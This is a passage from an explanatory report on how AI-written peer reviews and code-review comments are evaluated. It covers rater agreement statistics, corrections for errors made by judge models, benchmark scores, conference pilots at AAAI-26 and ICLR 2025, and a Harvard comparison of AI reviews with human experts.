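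This could have affected the ratings in either direction. *Label Over Logic?* found that people preferred comments with a human label, which would put the models at a disadvantage. But a scientist who expected little from an AI review may have been generous when it made a good point, and the quotations may have made its evidence look stronger.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites a study in which two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria, so AI reviews can do well without a label, at least when editors rate whole reviews. But in another study the paper cites, of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. King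 and Worthington's own experiment at Harvard found AI reviews better on every measure, whereas the study in this section found them less correct.

### Two scientists, one criticism

For the 908 criticisms with two raters, the scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Both said "correct" for 743 and "not correct" for 36, and they disagreed about the other 129.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since both raters said "correct" most of the time. Two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, correct for this with the same formula:

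(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 give very different results here, 0.28 and 0.82, because they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose each scientist rated 88.9% of the criticisms "correct", which is the average of the two scientists' rates.

- Kappa imagines two raters who answer at random but keep these proportions. They would agree with probability 0.889² + 0.111² ≈ 0.80, so kappa is (0.858 − 0.803)/(1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.28.
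- AC1 assumes that raters guess only on difficult cases, and that these are rare when nearly all the answers are the same. Its estimate of chance agreement is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 ≈ 0.20, so AC1 is (0.858 − 0.197)/(1 − 0.197) ≈ 0.82.

The CMU team relies mainly on the agreement statistic AC1, and its value here counts as "almost perfect" by a common convention. This describes the ratings as a whole reasonably well, but a comparison of correctness depends on the few criticisms that scientists rated incorrect. When one scientist called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one called it incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time (72/201).

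A single "not correct" rating is therefore weak evidence that a criticism is false. Random disagreement between raters would usually hide a difference between reviewers rather than create one, so the models probably did make more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but the exact error rates are less certain. Raters also agreed more about AI criticisms (kappa 0.47) than human ones (0.12), possibly because the AI reviewers quoted the passages they objected to, which makes a mistake easier to confirm.

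The scientists agreed least about significance. When both raters considered a criticism correct, they gave it the same significance score 59.9% of the time. Both raters gave fully positive ratings to only 277 of the 908 criticisms (30.5%).

### Correcting the judge's errors

The CMU team also wanted to know how often different reviewers make the same criticism. They counted two criticisms as the same if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says that a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms count as different even though both are about the same figure.

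The team had 65,704 pairs to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge. They first tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled themselves. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (sensitivity, *Se* = 0.871) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (specificity, *Sp* = 0.968).

A specificity of 0.968 sounds high, but it causes problems when matches are rare. If *p* is the true share of matching pairs, the share that the judge labels as matching is

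*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

The first term covers the real matches that the judge finds, and the second the false ones it adds. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a method that its inventors devised for medical screening tests:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

If the judge labels 5% of pairs as matches, the corrected share is (0.05 − 0.032)/0.839 ≈ 2.1%. In 1,000 pairs, about 19 of the 50 labeled matches would be real and 31 would be false.

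| Pairs of different reviewers | Judged the same | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two AIs | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the human figure but hardly changes the AI one. It also depends on very few errors, since GPT-5.4 wrongly matched only three of the 94 non-matching pairs in the test. With two errors, the human figure would be about 4.6%, and with four, about 2.1%. None of the test pairs consisted of two human criticisms, so the team had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for such pairs.

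### How much the reviewers overlap

By these figures, two AI reviewers overlap about six times as often as two human reviewers. Much of that difference comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers each make the same *n* distinct criticisms, only *n* of the *n*² possible pairs match, so the overlap rate is only 1/*n* even when they agree completely.

On the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, the human reviewers averaged 8.6 criticisms each and the AI reviewers 4.2. If no reviewer repeats a criticism, the highest possible overlap rates are therefore about 12% for the human reviewers and 24% for the AI reviewers. The AI reviewers reached roughly 88% of their maximum and the human reviewers 29% of theirs, which suggests the AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as the human reviewers, rather than six times. This estimate is rough because individual reviews contain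 some repetition.

A simpler measure is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also makes. A second human reviewer made 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer made 27.1%. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

The reverse comparison shows why human reviews make a poor answer key. Of the AI criticisms, 26.0% were ones that no human reviewer had made. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, almost the same as the 84.4% for AI criticisms that a human had also made.

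To see how the reviews might work together, the team combined them into panels of three. This table gives averages per paper.

| Panel | Criticisms | Fully positive | Fully positive and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI left the number in the last column unchanged and gave authors fewer criticisms to read, so the team recommends this panel to journals that want to keep the present amount of useful feedback. The last column makes the all-AI panel look worse than it is. If two reviewers both point out a serious flaw, the author learns about it, but the column does not count it. Each AI reviewer was also limited to five criticisms, so three could provide at most fifteen.

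### PeerReview Bench

Repeating a 469-hour study for every new model would be impractical, so the team built an automated version called PeerReview Bench. It uses 78 of the 82 papers, because the other four had no fully positive human criticisms.

For each paper, the benchmark lists the fully positive human criticisms, ten on average. Recall is the share of these that the AI reviewer also makes, and GPT-5.4 judges whether two criticisms match. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that a judge model rates fully positive. As in MetaCritique, a good criticism that is not on the list gets credit, but only in the precision score.

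| AI reviewer | Limit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | None | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |

The top row is the CMU team's own reviewing tool, which they released with the benchmark. GPT-5.4 moves from near the bottom of this table to the top when its limit rises from five criticisms to fifteen, so the ranking depends on the limit as well as the model. A reviewer limited to five distinct criticisms can usually match no more than about half of a ten-item list.

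The precision scores are much higher than the scientists' own ratings would suggest. Three models appear in both the original study and the benchmark:

| Model | Fully positive according to scientists | Benchmark precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The models wrote new reviews for the benchmark with slightly newer software, but that is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's rise of 29 percentage points. The judge's instructions probably contributed. Scientists had to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had any slight doubt about it, whereas the judge model accepts one whose main point is valid even if a detail is wrong. The judge must also count a criticism as significant if addressing it would genuinely improve the paper, and must ask for more evidence only in extreme cases. The rise also differs greatly between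 models, so the benchmark exaggerates the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The team warns that precision scores may be unreliable when the critic and judge come from the same model family.

The team defends the use of a judge model by comparing it with the second scientist. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second scientist did. But if both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the first scientist about 89% of the time. The judge's high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise a false criticism.

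A better test uses the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of them, ten of which came from AI reviewers. It also rejected 41 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, 29 of which came from human reviewers. The team found that it tended to accept claims written in precise technical language and to take informal wording too literally. For example, one human reviewer objected that several figures were "not referred to in the main text". GPT-5.4 rejected this because the text did cite them, but both scientists took the complaint to mean that the paper never properly discussed them.

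When the team used GPT-5.4 to filter the criticisms from a panel of three human reviewers, the number of fully positive criticisms that only one reviewer had made fell from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper. An editor who relied on this filter would lose about half of these useful criticisms.

Using several judge models may not solve the problem. When rating significance, any two of the three judges the team tested gave the same score at least 85% of the time, but they agreed with a scientist only 54–65% of the time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a panel of three judges from different developers, which were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. Those judges only had to decide whether a review had identified a particular planted error, so shared opinions about what matters in a paper would have had less influence.

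Recall has a different weakness, because it depends on which criticisms the human referees wrote. *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark based on 3,900 computer science conference papers, addresses this by sorting criticisms into categories and skipping any category that a paper's human reviews do not cover. It also uses the discussions between authors and reviewers to remove unreliable reviews. PeerReview Bench uses the scientists' ratings to remove bad criticisms, but it cannot add good ones that every referee missed. For most papers, its list of criticisms also reflects one scientist's opinion of what is significant, since only 27 papers had a second rater.

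*PremiseCheck* (2026) reuses the scientists' correctness ratings as one of its tests for programs that fact-check reviews. A program may lose points for accepting a criticism that one scientist rejected but a second would have accepted. Two older data sets in *PremiseCheck* reduce this risk. In one, three graduate students rate each premise of a reviewer's argument, and the median is the score. In the other, experienced researchers read the authors' reply before deciding whether a reviewer's statement is reliable.

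## AAAI-26 and ICLR 2025: what recipients said about critiques and what they changed

The scientists in the CMU study rated criticisms of papers that journals had already published, so their ratings had no practical consequences. The stakes are higher for people who receive a critique of their own work or must decide what happens to that work. Researchers can ask these people whether the critique was useful and can also record what they changed after reading it, and the two measures can give very different results.

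### The AAAI-26 survey

AAAI is a large annual AI research conference. For its 2026 meeting, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one review written by a language model. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the pilot in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The AI review was clearly labeled and appeared beside at least two human reviews. It gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

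OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. It examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed gap in earlier work), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each human or AI review. They rated their agreement with its statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and nine of the statements allowed a comparison of human and AI reviews.

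| Statement about the review | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Conveyed the paper's significance accurately | Positive, but smaller |
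| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |
| Made technical errors | −0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

A plus sign means the AI reviews did better, and a minus sign means they did worse. The largest difference is about two-thirds of a step on the five-point scale. Respondents thought the AI reviews both found and made more technical errors than the human reviews, much like CriticGPT's critiques of code.

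Respondents also left 320 usable written comments. The most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly, followed by complaints that they nitpicked and were too long. Yet in the ratings, human reviews scored slightly lower than AI reviews on conveying significance. Some who complained may have been comparing the AI review with an ideal review instead of the human reviews alongside it.

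### Useful, but rarely decisive

Of the people who rated an AI review, 53.9% agreed that the AI reviews were useful and 20.2% disagreed. Only committee members were asked whether the review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 13.8% agreed while 55.6% disagreed. The committee submitted 1,434 responses about AI reviews, so the 13.8% represents about 200 responses.

A review can be useful without changing anyone's evaluation, for example by confirming a doubt a committee member already had or showing an author an error that is easy to fix. Committee members could also read the human reviews, and many had reviewed the paper themselves. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

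The 13.8% figure is self-reported, and people may not notice or admit that a review influenced them. Some of the reviews contained mistakes, so not every change would have been an improvement. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group for estimating how many decisions the reviews altered.

### Who answered, and what they had at stake

The survey was voluntary. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so at least 97% of the 22,977 AI reviews received no author rating. People with strong opinions about AI or about their own reviews may have been more likely to respond. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection.

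The overall averages also combine authors and committee members in different proportions for the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 29% of the ratings of AI reviews but 65% of the ratings of human reviews. If every author rated every review 0 and every committee member rated every review 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though neither group preferred AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues also compared the groups separately and found a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors than among committee members. The mix of respondents therefore doesn't explain the whole preference, but it makes the sizes of the combined differences unreliable.

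Authors have a stake in whether their papers are accepted. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) collected 24,638 ratings of reviews from NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews that recommended acceptance. The researchers used ratings by people who had not written the papers to account for real differences in review quality.

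At AAAI-26, this bias would mainly have lowered the ratings of human reviews, because the AI reviews made no recommendation on acceptance. When a paper was rejected in the first phase, its authors received the questionnaire along with the decision. But AI reviews were rated more thorough than human reviews for both accepted and rejected papers, so disappointment alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

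Length is another likely source of bias. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repeated summaries, copied abstracts and other useless text, which raised their average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either an original or a padded version. Padding raised the overall score by about half a point on a seven-point scale. On a five-point scale like the one at AAAI-26, it raised the rating for coverage by 0.83, more than the AI reviews' lead of 0.48 on thoroughness. Respondents at AAAI-26 complained that the AI reviews were long, but they may also have rated them higher because of it.

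Labeling the reviews as AI-written could have raised or lowered respondents' ratings. Some respondents objected to AI reviewing on principle, but 57.8% had expected the AI reviews to be useful before they saw any. Although 55.6% agreed that the reviews showed capabilities beyond what they had expected from AI, that may have been a lower standard than they would apply to a colleague.

Heng Li points out that authors at AAAI-26 did not have to respond to the AI review point by point, as they would to a journal referee's report. Readers can more easily appreciate a long list of suggestions when they are free to ignore most of it. Li also cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

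### Errors added to AAAI papers

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on planted errors. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 make 783 separate changes to them, such as removing an important comparison or misinterpreting data. The system then reviewed each altered paper. A judge model counted an error as caught only if the review explicitly identified it, and had to quote the review to support its decision. For comparison, the team produced reviews with a single prompt.

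Two people independently checked 35 of the planted errors to see whether they were serious enough to belong in a review.

| Type of error | Caught with one prompt | Caught by the full system | Valid according to both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
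| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full system caught about 500 of the errors and the single prompt caught 336, so the extra stages helped considerably. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the model left some out when it compiled the review.

The last column makes the recall scores harder to interpret. Both checkers considered nine of the 35 errors too minor to mention in a review, and they disagreed about another four. A review that sensibly ignores a minor error loses a point, so the benchmark rewards some of the nitpicking that survey respondents disliked. The two types of error that the system caught least often were also the two that the checkers accepted least often. The benchmark does not measure false claims, so it cannot show whether the extra stages also produced more of them.

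The survey and the benchmark agree that the system is good at finding technical errors. Neither shows what people did with the reviews.

### ICLR 2025: feedback on human reviews

An experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 did measure changes, though the AI critiqued the human reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which looked for vague comments, questions the submission had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

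The system made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted suggestions separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicky ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. About an hour after submitting their reviews, reviewers received the suggestions, which they could ignore and which authors never saw.

Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. No reviews were eligible for feedback in the first group, half were in the second, and all were in the third. This gave 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls. Because selection was random, any systematic difference between the two sets of reviews should be an effect of the feedback.

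Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system had no suggestions for 2,692 others, and the feedback for the remaining 829 failed automatic quality checks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls.

The difference of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the effect of being selected because it leaves out the 3,521 selected reviews that received no feedback. If their reviewers revised at the control rate, the share for the whole selected group was about 24%, and the difference was about 14 points. That is still a large effect, but some of it may have come from the reminder to look at the review again, since reviewers in the control group received no message.

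A model compared the revised reviews with the feedback and estimated that 89% of the revised reviews incorporated at least one suggestion. Reviewers adopted about 12,200 of the 69,836 suggestions they received, or about 17.5%.

### Were the revised reviews better?

To find out whether the revisions were improvements, Thakkar and colleagues showed two AI researchers the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

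This is strong evidence about the sampled reviews, but they were not typical, because the team chose reviews that had received three or four suggestions and incorporated more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore describes revisions by reviewers who followed most of the advice. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Goldberg and colleagues' experiment shows that length alone can raise a rating. Comparing them with reviews revised without feedback would show how much the AI suggestions added.

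The published examples also show why a more specific review may not be a better one. One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper appeared to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question is more precise and no longer asks for something already in the paper, but answering it may require another experiment. In another example, the reviewer copied two questions from the feedback word for word.

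Feedback of this kind can also make a mistaken criticism clearer and more persuasive. The system was supposed to point out misunderstandings, but it rarely did, because each correction required certainty and a supporting quotation from the paper. Most of its suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific.

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the feedback. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but questioned the substance of the suggestions and resisted advice that challenged their authority to judge the paper. One had written that a paper's topic made it unsuitable for ICLR. The feedback suggested explaining why, which is reasonable advice whether or not the objection was fair.

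### Later discussion and decisions

Thakkar and colleagues also followed the papers through the next stage, in which authors reply to their reviews.

| Outcome | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during discussion | 30.6% | 31.7% |
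| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and Thakkar and colleagues interpret them as greater engagement. Authors may have written more because reviewers gave them clearer points to answer, or because reviewers asked for more, as in the Llama example. We can't tell which from word counts.

The acceptance rates of papers with at least one selected review and papers with none differed by 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. A change in the acceptance rate also would not show whether the conference had chosen better papers.

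### Do authors revise their papers?

Revising a paper can take weeks, compared with a few minutes for a review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI feedback would lead authors to revise their papers. The study randomly assigned about half of 31,020 papers posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 to receive feedback. Authors in that half received an email with a link to a critique of their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check.

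Within a month, the papers in the feedback group had 12.55% more revisions than the controls. The baseline was only about 0.04 revisions per paper, so the increase was one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 78 across the whole feedback group.

This probably understates how many authors found the feedback useful. Many may never have opened the link, and others may have saved their changes for a later version. But an extra revision does not show that the paper improved, and the control group received no email, so some of the effect might have come from the email serving as a reminder. Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They found signs that the feedback group made more changes of substance, though they describe that analysis as exploratory.

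The ICLR and arXiv results also show that a measure of changed behaviour depends heavily on how much effort the change takes. ICLR reviewers were already in the middle of a review period and had to edit only a few paragraphs, so the much smaller response from arXiv authors isn't evidence that the feedback they received was worse.

### Code review in daily use

Programmers revise their code all the time, and many software projects make the records public. When an AI reviewer comments on a proposed change, researchers can check whether the programmer then edits the code. OpenAI's figure of 52.7% for its own reviewer is a measure of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of the reactions users left on comments were positive.

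They put precision ahead of recall because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a developer who called the first versions of a review bot "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". A programmer may ignore a correct comment because earlier ones were wrong.

Other studies report very different rates, largely because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion thread as resolved. By that measure, 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot were resolved, compared with 67.2% from Cursor and 54.8% from OpenAI's Codex.

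*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports a 16.6% adoption rate for AI suggestions, based on a much stricter test than whether a thread was closed. A suggestion counted as adopted only if the line in question changed, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived in the final version. Closing a thread takes one click and may mean only that the programmer has read the comment.

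### Why acting on a comment does not prove it right

Let *p* be the share of comments that are right, *a* the share of right comments that programmers act on, and *b* the share of wrong comments that they act on. The share of all comments that lead to a change is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose 60% of a reviewer's comments are right, and programmers act on 70% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. They then act on 42% + 10% = 52% of all comments. A second reviewer is right only 40% of the time, but its users are more trusting and act on 85% of the right comments and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 34% + 18% = 52% again. We can't tell from the action rate alone which reviewer is right more often, and the rate rises if people become more willing to accept whatever the reviewer writes.

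In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of surveyed developers worried that reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. They add that programmers often make the requested changes with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Some of the 52.7% may therefore reflect how easily programmers could hand the comment to a model. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of a comment being resolved was whether it included replacement code the programmer could apply directly.

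Adopting a suggestion may also make the code worse. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compared source files before and after developers adopted suggestions. On average, AI suggestions added 0.24 lines of code and slightly increased complexity, while human suggestions added 0.09 lines and slightly reduced it. More code is sometimes necessary, for example to handle a missing value, so these averages don't prove that the AI suggestions were bad, but they do show that adoption and improvement need to be measured separately.

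Even when a comment is right, a change to the code may not fix the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example. A reviewer points out that a function accepts −3 as a quantity, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four revisions:

1. The programmer reformats the line. The website marks the comment as outdated, but the function behaves as before.
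2. A new check rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
3. The programmer moves the check into a separate function and corrects it, which fixes the problem.
4. A later change to that function lets zero through again.

A study that checked only whether the line had changed would count the first revision as a success. A study that tested only the reviewer's example, −3, would count the second revision as a success and miss that the problem returned in the fourth.

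Alenezi built artificial revision histories for 441 such problems and applied a rule that treats an outdated comment as resolved. When a problem was still present, the rule wrongly marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The match with Copilot's resolution rate is a coincidence. The programs were small, and Alenezi designed the histories to include partial fixes and relapses, so the result shows that the rule can fail badly but doesn't show how often it fails in real projects.

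### Why ignoring a comment does not prove it wrong

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions in which a programmer had replied to an AI comment but the thread was still unresolved. In 114, the programmer had accepted the comment and usually fixed the problem, but had not closed the thread. In another 112, the programmer explained that the code was intentional. The programmer said the comment was incorrect in only 67 discussions, about one in seven.

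Other programmers agreed with the comment but postponed the work, passed it to someone else or accepted the flaw as a reasonable trade-off. One agreed that an interface needed clearer error codes and promised to address this in a later change. Counting every unresolved comment as a false alarm would misclassify comments like this one, which the programmer agreed with.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports similar reasons. Of 383 AI suggestions that developers discussed but did not adopt, 28.7% were incorrect. For 24.0%, the developer made a different fix, so the reviewer may have identified a real problem but proposed a poor solution. The strict test for adoption counts these comments as failures, even though they may have served their purpose as critiques.

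Both samples cover only comments that somebody answered. Cynthia and colleagues had 15,652 unresolved comments, of which 1,056 received a reply. The rest may have gone unanswered because they were wrong, trivial or never read.

Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. Programmers at OpenAI changed the code after 53% of the model reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. The reviewer may make more mistakes on Codex's code, or people may care less about improving code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues regard the two rates as similar and take them as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by the same underlying model.

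Tracking code after it enters use would provide better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's accepted changes now need later bug fixes, which is closer to what a reviewer is meant to achieve. But they describe no comparison group, and the models that write the code have improved over the same period. A company could isolate the reviewer's effect by hiding its comments on a random share of low-risk changes and comparing how many bugs later appear in each group, much as ICLR withheld feedback from half of its reviews.

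## AI reviews against paid human experts: the Harvard comparison

*Review Arcade* (2026) points out that the AI reviews at AAAI-26 may have earned high ratings partly because the human reviews beside them were so uneven. In October 2026, King and Worthington at Harvard University compared AI reviews with stronger human reviews, written by well-paid experts and already praised by authors and former journal editors.

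The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers feedback on a paper before they submit it to a journal. Experts in the field choose a reviewer from another institution, who reads an anonymised copy of the whole paper and writes at least a page and a half of advice. Reviewers who do well are likely to get more paid work. The study covered all 124 eligible papers submitted to the service from 2019 to 2026. Ten papers had two reviewers, so there were 134 reviews. In a survey a week after delivery, 65 of 74 authors rated the quality of their review high or very high.

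Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the paper and the human reviewers' guidelines but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt designed for it and searched the web about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging and left out the judging criteria, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the judge.

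Even in the matched condition, the human reviewers could also read supplementary files, while the model's training data might include work published after the paper was submitted. King and Worthington tested separately for the effect of that advantage.

### Win rates and error rates

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, chose the better review in each pair, both overall and in up to seven areas: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It also scored each review from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, with the order of the reviews reversed the second time, and a review won only if it was chosen both times.

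GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its choice changed with the order, so no human review won. (One figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). King and Worthington report that AI reviews ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs, overall and in every area. The editors' result is probably the low end of that range.

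If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the editors' rate of preferring the AI review is about 70% to 95%. It should be wider if all three editors saw the same ten pairs. Even so, the editors probably favored the AI reviews less often than GPT-5.5 did. If their preference rate had also been 98.5%, they would have chosen four or more human reviews in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

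A win rate near 100% also does not show that the AI reviews were much better. If every AI review contained one more useful point than the human review, and the judge only counted useful points, the AI would win every time.

The other main result concerns accuracy. King and Worthington checked claims from the human reviews and the matched AI reviews against the papers, and counted a claim as incorrect if the paper contained evidence against it.

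| Reviews | Claims assessed | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, matched condition | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% |
| Human | 956 | 152 | 15.9% |

The AI rate of incorrect claims is about a third of the human rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Bias could still explain part of it. In the CMU study, GPT-5.4 judged informally worded human criticisms too harshly, and any automated check of claims could make the same mistake. But for the two rates to be equal, about 100 of the 152 human claims marked incorrect would have to be correct.

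If the audit is roughly right, about one claim in six in the human reviews conflicted with the paper, which is surprising given that most authors were very satisfied with them. The authors may have ignored the mistakes because the rest of the review was useful, much as raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques despite the invented flaws.

### What each control rules out

Language models tend to favour their own writing, so King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the reviewer. This rules out the simplest form of the bias, but the judge could still prefer AI-written text in general. King and Worthington note that other researchers have found such a preference.

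To test for that preference, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and when the comparison was limited to reviews of similar length. Wording, layout and length are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But rewriting does not change which problems a review raises, so GPT-5.5 could still have preferred the kinds of criticism that models tend to make.

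Reversing the order of the reviews guards against position bias. A judge that always picked the first review would leave every pair undecided, and one that guessed at random would leave about half undecided. GPT-5.5 left only two undecided, so its choices were very consistent.

The judge, GPT-5.5, also had to use a fixed list of topics for each paper. A model drew up the list from the paper alone and left out topics that didn't apply, such as figures and tables if the paper had none. This prevented the judge from reading the reviews and then deciding that the topics the AI had covered were the ones that mattered. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports the objection that a language model had generated the broader set of areas, and nobody had compared them with areas chosen by people. The fixed list doesn't address this objection, which mainly weakens the results for the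 separate areas.

Another worry is that a fluent review might win even if its criticisms had little basis in the paper. Checking claims against the papers addresses this, as does a later test in which GPT-5.5 received the full paper along with the reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The original result therefore did not depend on keeping the paper from the judge.

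### Do models share the same taste?

Heng Li objects to using one language model to judge another because "AIs think alike". He cites *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviews were also more alike in content and wording than the human ones, and the difference grew when the team compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

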